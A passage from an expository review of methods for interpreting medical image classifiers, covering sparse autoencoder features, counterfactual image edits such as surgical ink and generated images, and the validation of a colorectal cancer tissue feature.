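Other teams have looked for sparse features in models that deal with disease. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, 2025) worked with chest X-rays, as did Abdulaal and colleagues and Renzulli and colleagues. Nakka (*Mammo-SAE*, 2025) analysed a mammography model. Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (*Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, 2026) and Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (*EXPOSE*, 2026) studied prostate cancer tissue.

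| Study | Network and layer | Features | Source of the names | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulaal and colleagues | Rad-DINO, image embedding | 49,152 | Claude, from radiologists' reports | Drawing X-rays with a feature added or removed |
| Renzulli and colleagues | MedCLIP, last layer | 8,192 | MedGemma, from images | Using the name to pick out matching images |
| Bouzid and colleagues | MAIRA-2, layer 15 of 32 | 16,384 | GPT-4o, from text | Predicting activations from the name, adding features |
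| Nakka | Mammo-CLIP, last hidden layer | 16,384 | Labels for masses and calcifications | Overlap with marked regions, zeroing features |
| Zafeiriou and colleagues | UNI2-h, layer 18 of 24 | 2,048 | Pathologists' outlines | Zeroing features, compared with random sets |
| Witte and colleagues | H0-mini, image embeddings | 3,840 | A classifier for the scanning set-up | Zeroing features before predicting relapse |

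Abdulaal and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the written reports for the ten X-rays that most activated each feature and asked what they had in common. The resulting descriptions include pacemakers, a curved spine, piercings and X-rays of women with no sign of disease. But in one of the paper's examples, Claude described a feature as an enlarged heart together with an abnormal aorta, although only five of the ten reports mentioned both and two mentioned neither.

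The team also had Claude write full reports from the names of the features active in each X-ray. A radiologist who didn't know which program had written each report edited or deleted 76% of the sentences in Claude's reports, compared with 84% for CheXagent, a model trained to write reports. Three of the changes to Claude's reports corrected clinically significant errors, compared with eight for CheXagent. This suggests that the names carry some real information, but the evidence is indirect because the radiologist judged the finished reports and not the names. It also comes from just ten X-rays and one reader.

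Bouzid and colleagues tested feature names more directly in MAIRA-2, which writes radiology reports from X-rays and accompanying text, and reported scores for nearly all the features. GPT-4o named each feature using samples that activated it strongly and samples that didn't activate it. A language model then used the name to predict whether the feature would be active on other samples. The team scored the predictions by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 when all predictions are right. Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, while 46% scored below 0.5, which the team treats as chance level.

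The team gave GPT-4o only text because they doubted it could read X-rays, so it could easily have missed the meaning of a visual feature. Some of the high-scoring features concerned the wording of reports, including one for the use of "however" in describing findings, which had an F1 of 0.93. The test also compares the top fifth of a feature's activations with samples where the feature is inactive, so it leaves out the middle of the range, as the easy version of Zimmermann and colleagues' task does.

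Renzulli and colleagues used a similar test with images, in which MedGemma both named the features and judged the names. They found 21 different names with an accuracy above 70% for the features, such as "pulmonary edema with cardiomegaly", but only two for MedCLIP's original units. However, there were 8,192 features and only 512 units, so these names amount to 0.26% of the features and 0.39% of the units. The whole distribution of accuracies is better evidence, because high values were more common for the features than for the units or for a control that paired names with the wrong features.

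Many of the 21 names still combine several findings. The features themselves may be mixtures, since heart failure often causes both an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, or MedGemma may have listed everything it detected in the top images.

### Matching features to regions

Nakka started from labels instead of naming the features automatically. He ranked the features by their average activation in mammograms with a mass, and separately in those with suspicious calcifications, then checked whether the top ten in each ranking were active in the regions that annotators had marked. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best average precision was 0.32 for masses and 0.28 for calcifications, and three of the ten mass features scored 0. Nakka concludes from example images that the calcification features match their regions well and the mass features only weakly, but on average the mass features scored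 higher.

The scores were much lower for Mammo-CLIP before fine-tuning, with none above 0.09. Nakka interprets this as a sign that the original model often relied on irrelevant background. But he trained the autoencoder only on activations from the fine-tuned model, so it may have split the original model's activations less cleanly.

One feature, number 15699, was active in a background area whether or not the mammogram showed calcifications. Nakka takes this as evidence that the model partly relies on a confounder. The evidence is weak, because a feature that raises every image's score by the same amount changes neither the ranking of the images nor the AUC. Feature 15699's high average activation was enough to put it among the top features even if it did nothing to separate the two groups.

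### Switching features on and off

An autoencoder makes it easy to change one feature at a time. A researcher sets the feature's activation to a new value, decodes the feature activations back into an activation vector, and runs the later layers on that vector. This can test whether the network uses the feature, if the change doesn't disturb other information.

Nakka set groups of features to zero. Keeping only about ten of the top features nearly restored the original AUC in several cases, while removing more than ten made it drop sharply. However, the top features are by definition the most active ones, and removing any very active features might do similar damage. Nakka doesn't report a comparison with other equally active features.

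Zafeiriou and colleagues included such a comparison. Their system assigns prostate tissue to Gleason patterns 3, 4 and 5, which describe increasingly abnormal glands. They trained an autoencoder on 4,048 biopsy slides, then trained it further on 812 tissue samples in which three pathologists had outlined structures such as cribriform glands (glands with many small holes). They trained extra weights to predict these outlines from as few features as possible, which let them name 69 of the 2,048 features. A separate network uses all 2,048 features to assign the Gleason patterns.

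Setting the named features for a pattern to zero reduced how often the network assigned that pattern:

| Pattern | Named features removed | Change on all 506 test slides | Change on 100 slides | Random sets on the same 100 slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.6% | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −48.7% | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −89.9% | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

The 20 random sets for each pattern matched the named features in number and roughly in how often they were active, but not in how strongly they activated. The named features make up 3.4% of the list but carry about 42% of the total activation in tumour tissue, so removing them may simply take away more of the input.

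That can't easily explain why removing the features for well-formed glands, which are typical of pattern 3, increased pattern 4 assignments by 52%. The network evidently treats these features as evidence against pattern 4. Removing the named features for pattern 4 left about half of the pattern 4 assignments unchanged, so the network must also use unnamed features.

Of the studies in the table, this one has the strongest evidence that a network uses named sparse features. But the second round of training shaped the features to fit the pathologists' outlines, so they didn't come from the autoencoder alone. The system resembles a concept bottleneck, but unnamed information can also reach the output. Sparsity reduced accuracy only slightly. On a measure of overlap with labelled regions, where 1 is perfect, a network given the sparse features scored 0.728, compared with 0.742 for the same design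 given the original activations. On slides from another hospital, the sparse version did better for patterns 4 and 5.

Witte and colleagues removed features to stop a model from using them. They had 8,141 pairs of prostate tissue images, with each pair showing the same tissue scanned with two different set-ups. They trained a linear classifier to identify the set-up from the sparse features, set the features with the largest weights to zero, and then trained another classifier to predict relapse within five years. Because the tissue in each pair is the same, the removed features are more likely to reflect scanning than disease. Removing them improved predictions across scanning conditions. The best number to remove depended on whether the test images came from the conditions used in training, which suggests that some of the features also carried useful information.

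Adding a feature has worked less well. Bouzid and colleagues selected features with high-scoring names, added a multiple of each feature's direction to MAIRA-2's activations, and had a language model compare the reports before and after. Even for the best of these features, only 11.3% of reports changed in the intended way and no other. About 35% of reports didn't change at all, and unintended changes were more common than intended ones. When the team added a feature named for notifying a doctor by telephone, one report newly described a collapsed lung. A name that accurately describes when a feature is active is therefore a poor guide to what adding it will do. Bouzid and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including features that still mix several concepts and a steering method that changes every position in the text equally.

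Abdulaal and colleagues had more success with two features they picked themselves. They trained an image generator to draw X-rays from Rad-DINO embeddings, then changed a feature and drew the result. Raising the pacemaker feature added a pacemaker to the image, and raising the enlarged-heart feature made the heart larger. These images show what the generator has learned to associate with each feature, but not whether a diagnostic classifier would use either one.

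### Whether the features belong to the network

Autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starts can learn different sparse features, according to a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose that Zafeiriou and colleagues cite. Zafeiriou and colleagues also cite Leask and colleagues (2025), who showed that the features need not be a complete or uniquely correct inventory of what a layer contains. For example, one autoencoder might have a single feature for pleural effusion, and another might have separate features for left-sided and right-sided effusions.

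Zafeiriou and colleagues tested their system with seven training runs, three of which started from newly trained autoencoders. For five of the six tissue structures, the AUC for locating the structure with the combined named features varied by less than 0.01. Comedonecrosis, a form of cell death inside glands, had only five features, and its AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.86. These results are reassuring for structures that pathologists have already outlined, because the outlines guide every run towards the same outcome, but they don't show that individual features recur across runs. Someone looking for an unknown sign of disease has no such outlines, and a feature that appears in only one run would be a doubtful discovery.

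Another objection is that even an untrained network might yield features with convincing names. A layer with random weights still preserves much of the image, as the probes for race showed. If a feature of such a network fired for pictures with two large dark areas, its top images might all be chest scans, and MedGemma could easily name it. Wesp and colleagues' control partly answers this objection, because the random network's features were much worse at recognising anatomy. They did not run the more direct test, which would be to have MedGemma name those features too and compare the scores.

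The language model may also make a feature seem more meaningful than it is, because it will usually produce a fluent medical phrase when asked what a set of X-rays has in common. Renzulli and colleagues' control with mismatched names shows that MedGemma doesn't accept just any phrase. But when the same model names features and judges those names, it can make the same mistake twice. If MedGemma took every hazy lung for pulmonary oedema, it would give that name to a feature for haziness and then confirm it on new images, whereas a radiologist would be more likely to notice the error.

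Some pathology studies have involved experts more. According to Zafeiriou and colleagues, a 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues combined sparse features with expert interpretation to describe tissue. Witte and colleagues describe ProtoMIL, a system in which experts identify features for ink marks and staining faults and switch those features off before the classifier uses them. Zafeiriou and colleagues named their own features using outlines drawn by several pathologists, but no pathologist has yet graded biopsies with the help of their system. They propose a study in which pathologists could see the map for each structure and check how the grade changes when its features are removed.

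## Changing the image to find what the model relies on

If a model's melanoma score depends on surgical ink, adding ink beside a mole should change the score. Unlike a probe, this kind of experiment compares an image with an altered version of itself. It is hard to change one property of an image without changing others.

### Changing the picture or the activations

Researchers can alter either the image or the activations. Suppose the last hidden layer of a melanoma network has three units, with weights of 1, 2 and 1 to the raw score:

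| Input | Activation vector | Raw score |
|---|---|---|
| Mole without ink | (2, 1, 0) | 4 |
| Same mole with ink | (2, 2, 1) | 7 |
| With ink, but second unit reset to 1 | (2, 1, 1) | 5 |

Adding ink to the image raises the score by 3, so the network relies on ink, at least for this mole. Comparing the scores doesn't show which units are responsible. Resetting the second unit to its value without ink removes 2 of the 3 points, so that unit accounts for most of the increase.

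An experiment on the activations alone would not have identified ink as the cause, because the second unit might also respond to a blue-whitish veil. Switching off sparse features has the same limitation, since it shows that a network uses a feature but not what the feature represents.

An unchanged score is harder to interpret. If the score jumps whenever a photograph contains ink or a ruler, removing only the ink from a photograph with both has no effect, even though the model responds to ink.

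### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether people and neural networks identify objects by shape or by texture. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and four networks trained on ImageNet sorted the images into 16 categories. The team recorded which responses matched the shape and which matched the texture.

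People chose the shape in 95.9% of these cases. The networks mostly chose the texture. AlexNet chose the shape in 42.9% of cases, GoogLeNet in 31.2%, ResNet-50 in 22.1% and VGG-16 in 17.2%. For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50's top label was "Indian elephant", at 63.9%, and none of its top three labels was a kind of cat. The shape percentages leave out responses that matched neither the shape nor the texture, and many of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

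The team had also tried simpler edits, such as black silhouettes and line drawings, which have little or no texture. The networks did much worse than people on these, but that could be just because the pictures look very different from the photographs used in training. The mixed images were meant to avoid this problem by looking more like natural photographs.

The preference for texture came largely from the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues gave every ImageNet picture the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer helped to predict the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape in 81% of cases. Networks have less need to learn shape when they train on ordinary ImageNet pictures. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct label among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ordinary pictures. The figure was 10.0% when the team trained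 and tested it on the repainted ones.

GoogLeNet has the floppy-ear detectors described at the start, yet its labels matched texture rather than shape in more than two thirds of cases. So finding ear detectors in a hidden layer doesn't show that ear shape will determine the label when the fur matches a different one. However, the experiment changed the texture of whole pictures, so it can't measure how much ears contribute.

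### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the mixed images favoured texture. In the image of a cat with elephant skin, the skin also includes colour and small pieces of outline, and it fills the background as well as the cat. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

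Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. This can give a different answer from the earlier test even for the same network. Suppose a network adds 1 to a category's score for a matching shape and 2 for a matching texture:

| Image | Cat score | Elephant score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 3 | 0 | Cat |
| Cat without texture | 1 | 0 | Cat |
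| Cat with elephant texture | 1 | 2 | Elephant |

The network tends to classify images by texture when texture and shape conflict, but it can recognise an ordinary cat without texture. The claim that a network "relies on texture" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies whether texture outweighs shape in a conflict or is necessary for recognition.

The team used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories. They cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt its overall shape, and used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They smoothed surfaces with a filter that keeps strong edges to reduce texture, and converted images to greyscale to remove colour. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered photographs:

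| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on images and captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Disrupting local shape reduced performance the most, though the drop was much smaller with modern training. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape and have no built-in preference for texture.

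The second part of that conclusion is more secure than the first, because the edits weren't equally strong. By the team's measures, shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left about 18% of the shape information, while smoothing left about 52% of the texture. A stronger blur left 35% of the texture but also removed more of the shape. The team acknowledges that the edits don't remove cues entirely, and that shuffling adds artificial block edges, which might confuse a network for reasons other than the loss of shape.

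The results fit the idea that parts such as ears matter. On a 224-pixel image, a 6 by 6 grid gives pieces about 37 pixels wide, so shuffling the pieces will split many ears or separate them from the head. But shuffling does the same to every other part, so a test of ear shape would have to alter only the ears.

### Everyday, medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues then applied the method to five collections each of everyday, medical and remote-sensing images, the last taken from above. To compare tasks with different numbers of categories, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and accuracy on unaltered images scores 1:

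rescaled accuracy = (accuracy after edit − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

If a network's accuracy falls from 80% to 50% and chance is 20%, the rescaled accuracy is 0.5.

Networks for everyday images depended most on local shape, and remote-sensing networks depended most on texture, which makes sense for categories such as fields and residential areas. The medical networks differed in what they relied on. Removing colour substantially lowered accuracy on most of the medical collections, though not on chest X-rays, which have no colour. Reducing texture had a moderate effect on images of tissue and blood cells, but less on retinal photographs and the skin lesion images in DermaMNIST.

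A probe might therefore decode lesion texture from a network that hardly relies on it. Results from one skin collection can't establish this for melanoma networks in general, especially because the filter preserves strong edges and might leave the brown lines of a bold pigment network visible. The filter also smooths the surrounding skin, so even a large drop in accuracy would not have shown that the lesion's texture mattered.

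### Surgical ink

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) marked real skin instead of adding ink digitally. They photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas before and after applying gentian violet, a dye that surgeons use. They ran the photographs through a network approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 images. They also cropped the marked photographs to remove the ink.

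| Photographs | Melanomas detected | Moles wrongly flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

The counts in the table follow from the published percentages. Specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8% when the team added ink, so the model classified more than half of the harmless moles as melanomas. The AUC fell much less because the ink raised the scores of both moles and melanomas, leaving much of their ranking intact. A clinic that applies a fixed threshold would therefore see a larger change than the drop in AUC suggests.

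This is strong evidence that the network's score depends on ink, since the same lesions appear in both sets. Winkler and colleagues suggest that melanomas in the training images had ink beside them more often than moles did, which would make ink a confounder, but their experiment doesn't test that explanation. The cropped photographs gave better results than the unmarked ones, which had no ink either, so cropping must have helped in some other way, perhaps by removing distracting skin or making the lesion fill more of the picture.

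### Skin photographs without the lesion

In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) hid the lesions in 872 images from the Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection, and 2,594 from the public ISIC Archive. They first blacked out each lesion but kept its outline, then covered the outline with a black rectangle, and finally enlarged the rectangle to at least 250 by 250 pixels in a 299 by 299 image. This last version hides about 70% of a typical picture.

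The team fine-tuned a new network on each version and tested it on images altered in the same way. Accuracy fell at each step, but even the networks trained on images with the largest rectangles did far better than chance. Their AUCs were above 0.67, the result that 157 dermatologists had achieved on 100 intact images in another study. The two results come from different images, so they don't show that a network given images without the lesion outperforms a dermatologist who can see it. When the team blacked out the images completely, the AUC was 0.5, the level expected by chance.

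Bissoto and colleagues attribute the remaining performance to traces of how clinics took and selected the photographs. The pattern persisted when they trained on ISIC and tested on the Atlas, so the two collections may share some of these traces. But the largest rectangle didn't remove every clue about the lesion. It grew beyond 250 pixels when needed to cover a lesion, so its size could still indicate a very large one. The visible skin might also show the patient's age or the part of the body, both of which dermatologists take into account.

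The experiment tests the image collections more than it tests any ordinary skin cancer network. A network that has to classify photographs without lesions will learn any useful pattern in the margins, but a network that sees the lesion might ignore the margins. The result shows that a shortcut is available, and finding out whether a particular network uses it requires a test like the one with ink.

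The team also added maps to the networks' input showing where experts had marked streaks, globules and three other medical signs, but performance didn't improve. Networks that received only these maps did worse than networks that received only the skin around the lesion. This may be partly because the maps recorded where a sign was but not whether it was typical or irregular.

### Altering an image until the diagnosis changes

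All these tests require a researcher to decide what to change. A generated counterfactual instead comes from a second network, the generator, which learns to alter an image so that the model's diagnosis changes but the image still looks realistic and resembles the original. Physicians then describe what changed, so the method can reveal a property that nobody thought to test.

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, applied this to five skin classifiers. One was DeepDerm, a reproduction of Esteva and colleagues' network, and two came from the smartphone apps Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. For each classifier, the team trained one generator on dermoscopy images and another on ordinary clinical photographs. Each generator made a "benign" and a "malignant" version of the same picture.

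The team removed pairs that did not get the intended diagnoses or had visible flaws. Two dermatologists then independently examined thousands of pairs without knowing which version was which. They recorded which version looked more like melanoma and which properties differed.

Darker pigmentation in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier. It usually went with a malignant score, as a dermatologist would expect, but not when the team tested ModelDerm, a classifier trained only on clinical photographs, on dermoscopy images. Of the ten highest-ranked properties across the classifiers on dermoscopy images, six described the lesion, including the number of colours, irregular pigment networks and a blue-whitish veil. The other four were pinkness, redness, brown spots and hair in the surrounding skin. The split on clinical photographs was also six to four.

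About 60% of the leading properties therefore concerned the lesion, and many of these are signs that dermatologists use. The team found no dermatological literature establishing the background properties as common signs of melanoma. The ranking reflects how often a difference appeared, not how much it moved the score, so the 60% doesn't measure how much of a classifier's decision rests on medical signs. A dermatologist could also miss a subtle change that had a large effect on the score.

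Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists about which version of an image looked malignant, but other classifiers were better at identifying real melanomas. A classifier can evidently respond to familiar signs without combining them well.

DeGrave and colleagues checked one background property without the generators, by shifting the colours of 20,260 dermoscopy images. DeepDerm gave pinker images lower melanoma scores, by up to 0.17 on average, and Scanoma gave them higher ones. Both directions matched what the dermatologists had found in the generated pairs. This is good evidence that lighting or camera settings can affect these classifiers. The team couldn't check most other properties this way, because no reliable tool could, for instance, add an irregular pigment network without changing anything else.

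### One attribute at a time in eyes and chest X-rays

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, used a generator called StylEx to separate the changes from one another. StylEx turns an image into 5,952 numbers, each controlling some aspect of its appearance, and redraws the image from them. For each classifier, the team discarded the first 2,048 numbers, which tended to cause coarse and unrealistic changes, and varied the rest one by one. They kept about ten that often moved the classifier's prediction by more than 0.15, and in a consistent direction.

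The team studied eight classification tasks using retinal photographs, photographs of the outer eye and chest X-rays. A panel that included an ophthalmologist, a chest radiologist, engineers and social scientists then looked at animations of each change. The panel's explanations fell into several groups:

| Task | What changed as the prediction rose | Panel's view |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spokes in the lens | Known sign |
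| High blood pressure | Narrower retinal arteries | Known sign |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Larger left side of the heart | Known sign |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker eyeliner | Probable confounder |
| Poor control of blood sugar | Paler eyelid margins | Possible new sign |

Eyeliner also raised the predicted probability that the patient was female. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the classifier may have used make-up as a clue to sex. The classifier for abnormal X-rays responded to exposure, perhaps because hospitals often use portable machines, whose image quality varies more, for sicker patients. The paper describes this effect as overexposure in one place and underexposure in another.

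The panel also needed to know how the images had been collected to explain another finding. A thicker corneal arcus, a pale ring that becomes more common with age, lowered the predicted probability of poor blood sugar control, although blood sugar tends to rise with age. The photographs came from an eye screening programme that referred its sickest patients elsewhere. The older patients who remained were therefore healthier than usual, which a physician could not have worked out from the images alone.

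Seven of the 15 attributes described in the paper's main results match signs that clinicians already knew. This count is based on the published descriptions and can't be generalised to all the attributes the method found, because an expert in each field first chose which ones the panel would discuss, favouring clear changes that looked physiologically plausible. In other cases the experts could see a change but couldn't describe or explain it.

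The possible new signs also depend on how good the classifiers are. Lang and colleagues aimed for AUCs of roughly 0.8 or more, but four of the eight classifiers fell below that, and the one for blood sugar control reached only 0.70. The paler eyelids show something about what that classifier responds to, but their connection with diabetes is still a hypothesis.

### When the new image is unrealistic

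A network can give an odd score to an edited image because no training image looked like it. If covering a lesion with a black square lowers the melanoma score by 0.5, the network may have relied on the lesion, or the square itself may have lowered the score. Placing an identical square on the surrounding skin can help separate these explanations. If that lowers the score by 0.4, most of the original effect may have come from the square.

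Retraining the network on the edited images, as Bissoto and colleagues did, makes the edits familiar to it, but the result then applies to the retrained network rather than the original. Photographing the same lesion with and without a property such as ink avoids both problems, although it only works for properties a researcher can safely add or remove.

Generators are meant to make edits more realistic, but an edited image can look convincing and still be medically impossible. *MiMICRI* presents a method that makes counterfactuals by replacing anatomical structures in heart images. Experts found these useful for reasoning about a model's predictions but had doubts about their plausibility and about whether the method would work on other kinds of images. One pointed out that it suits organs with well-defined, easily replaced parts. Skin lesions often lack such parts.

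Some generators use diffusion, which builds an image gradually out of noise. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a study of retinal images, reports that realistic results depend heavily on both diffusion and the choice of classifier. Pixel changes too small for people to see can alter an ordinary classifier's prediction, so a generator can change the prediction without showing anything meaningful. The study therefore used classifiers trained to resist such changes. This helps produce images a physician can interpret, but they may explain the more resistant classifier rather than the one a clinic already uses.

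### When several properties change together

A generator may also change several things at once, even if it is trained, as DeGrave and colleagues' was, to make only changes that push the prediction in the desired direction. Suppose a generator lightens a lesion and adds hair, and the melanoma score falls from 0.8 to 0.3. If lightening the lesion alone lowers the score to 0.4 and adding hair alone lowers it to 0.75, the lesion's colour explains most of the fall. Comparing the images before and after both changes gives only the combined effect, so those two scores have to be measured separately.

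Looking at many pairs helps if the properties don't always change together. A separate edit, such as the colour shift, is better because it tests the property directly. StylEx varies one number at a time, which usually makes the changes easier to describe, but disentanglement is a problem here too. If the training images nearly always show eyeliner with mascara, one number may well control both.

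### Planting a false cue

Researchers can test an inspection method by giving a network a flaw on purpose. For example, they could add a small mark to the melanoma images in the training set but not to the mole images. They would then confirm that adding the mark to a new mole image raises its melanoma score, and test whether someone who doesn't know about the mark can discover it with the method.

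In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran this kind of experiment on partly artificial image collections. They tested methods that highlight influential pixels, use concept activation vectors, or rank the training images by their influence on a prediction. None was effective when the user didn't know what cue to look for, and less visible cues, such as a blurred background, were especially hard to detect. The methods that highlight pixels also sometimes pointed to a false cue in networks that didn't rely on it.

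The result for concept activation vectors is understandable, since someone has to suspect background blur before collecting examples of it. The false alarms are more troubling for a clinic, because they mean a highlighted ruler isn't enough to show that a network relies on rulers. Adding or removing the ruler would test directly whether it does.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers a partial reply. According to its subtitle, some of these methods may be effective at detecting unknown false cues, and the paper proposes a common way to score different kinds of explanation on this task. Both papers compare explanations from networks that rely on the planted cue with explanations from networks that don't. A hospital usually has only one network and no clean version to compare it with, so an explanation could contain a detectable trace of the cue and still be of little use there.

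Grisi and colleagues also planted a confounder by linking tissue class to hospital, but they didn't test whether a pathologist could find it by inspection.

Generated counterfactuals should have an advantage when the cue is unknown, because nobody has to name it in advance. The eyeliner and the pink skin are encouraging examples. A planted cue would test this more rigorously, especially if it were as subtle as a blurred background. The generator would have to reproduce the blur, and the physician would have to notice it and not dismiss it as a flaw in the generated picture.

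## When a model's feature counts as a finding about disease

Lang and colleagues' classifier for poor blood sugar control responded to pale eyelid margins, but that doesn't make pale eyelid margins a sign of diabetes. The claim that a model has revealed a sign of disease rests on four premises, and each calls for its own kind of evidence:

| Premise | Evidence that bears on it | A case where it fails |
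|---|---|---|
| Stability: the feature recurs in the model | Retraining from new random starts or on other patients | The sparse features for comedonecrosis, which located it well in some training runs and less well in others |
| Agreement: experts agree on what the feature shows | Independent descriptions, then recognition in new images | An AlexNet unit that people named "windows" and Network Dissection named "chequered" |
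| Reliance: the model uses the feature | Altering the property and checking the score | The colour red, which got a high TCAV score in a network that probably didn't rely on it |
| Association: the named property goes with the disease | Measuring the property in new patients | Surgical ink, in any clinic that marks moles and melanomas alike |

If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the whole claim would have only a 41% chance.

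A property can also pass the association test for an uninteresting reason. Eyeliner may well be associated with low haemoglobin in many populations, because both are more common in women. That association should disappear when researchers compare women only with other women, so the test has to adjust for known explanations such as sex.

If pale eyelid margins were associated with high blood sugar in new patients, they would be a sign of it even if the classifier had relied on something else. But in that case they would not explain the classifier's scores, and the classifier would have led to the discovery only by luck.

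### Tumour cells beside fat

In the fullest attempt to establish such a finding, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict from tissue slides which patients would die of colorectal cancer (*Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*). The slides came from the archive of the Medical University of Graz in Austria, and all the patients had stage II or III cancer. At these stages, a better forecast could help doctors decide who needs chemotherapy and for how long.

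The network gives each patient a risk score f. Whenever a patient i dies, training compares that patient with everyone still under observation at the time:

e^fᵢ / Σⱼ e^fⱼ

This is the softmax function again, applied to patients instead of classes. If three patients have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the ratio is 0.67 when the patient with the highest score dies first and 0.09 when the patient with the lowest score does. Training maximizes the product of these ratios, which raises the scores of patients who die early, but nobody specifies which tissue features the network should use.

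| Graz patients | Cases | Network's AUC | AUC of the tumour-adipose feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development, 1984–2007 | 3,652 | – | – |
| Validation, 1984–2007 | 1,239 | 0.698 | 0.661 |
| Validation, 2008–2013 | 738 | 0.686 | 0.682 |

The AUCs are for predicting death from the cancer within five years. The last column refers to a feature that Wulczyn and colleagues found while trying to explain the network's scores. Nine standard variables, including age, tumour grade and how far the cancer had spread, explained only 18% of the variance in those scores. They therefore grouped tissue patches into 200 clusters, using embeddings from a separate network that measures how alike images look. The amounts of each cluster in a patient's tumour explained 73% of the variance in the scores in the older validation set and 80% in the newer one. Ten of the clusters alone explained 57% and 61%.

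The cluster most strongly linked to high risk scores shows small groups of moderately or poorly differentiated tumour cells (cells that have lost much of their normal structure) next to fat. The team named it the tumour-adipose feature. Its patches had an average risk score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next cluster and 1.03 for patches where the tumour had invaded small vessels, an established warning sign. The feature predicted survival even among tumours in the same depth category. This matters because tumour next to fat could mean only that the cancer had grown deep into the bowel wall, which pathologists already record.

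The evidence for agreement is good. Five people, two of them pathologists, judged whether each of 200 patches showed the feature. Half of the patches did, and individual accuracy ranged from 87% to 95.5%.

The evidence that the network relies on the feature is weaker. The high scores show that the network responds to patches containing the feature, but those patches may have other things in common. The study doesn't report testing whether replacing the fat in an image lowers the score. Since the clusters came from another network's embeddings, the feature may not match any single direction in the survival network's own hidden layers. Clusters can also reflect how a slide was made. Pathologists described one of the ten as out-of-focus regions with mostly low-grade tumour. This cluster was associated with lower risk scores in the older validation set, but the association wasn't significant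 in the newer one.

### Two pathologists in Monza

*Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) tested the feature without the network. Two pathologists studied example patches from Graz and practised on archived cases. They then examined slides from 258 consecutive patients with stage II or III colon cancer at a hospital in Monza, Italy. They used ordinary microscopes, worked independently and did not know the patients' outcomes. They recorded the feature in each patient as absent, present in one place, present in several places or widespread.

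The two pathologists chose the same category for 72% of patients, and they agreed on whether the feature was widespread for 90%. Two people guessing at the same rates would agree about two thirds of the time, so the kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.69. L'Imperio and colleagues note that published kappas for invasion of small vessels, which pathologists assess routinely, are only 0.23 to 0.28 on the same standard stain. After settling their disagreements together, the two pathologists found the feature in 120 patients, and it was widespread in 63 of them.

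The study reports survival as hazard ratios, which compare death rates. If 5 in 100 patients without the feature die in a given year, a hazard ratio of 1.87 means that about 9 in 100 patients with it do. The table gives the ratios after adjustment for stage, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Comparison | Death from any cause | Death from colorectal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Several places or widespread, against less | 1.55 (1.07–2.25) | 1.86 (0.95–3.62) |
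| One place, against none | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
| Several places, against none | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
| Widespread, against none | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

The top row shows the comparison the team chose in advance as its main test. The feature predicted death from any cause, but the result for deaths from colorectal cancer was not statistically significant. Only 36 of the 123 deaths were recorded as being from the cancer, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. The widespread feature predicted both outcomes. It still did after adjustment for age, sex, grade, tumour type, vessel invasion and location, with ratios of 1.79 and 2.19, although the lower limit for cancer deaths was then only 1.01.

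L'Imperio and colleagues say the association depends on how much of the feature is present. Their figures look more like a threshold, because patients with the feature in one or several places had no higher risk than patients without it. Those groups contained only 26 and 31 people, too few to settle the question. The study also covers only one hospital and two pathologists, and several members of the Graz team took part in it.

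### A pattern people had also found

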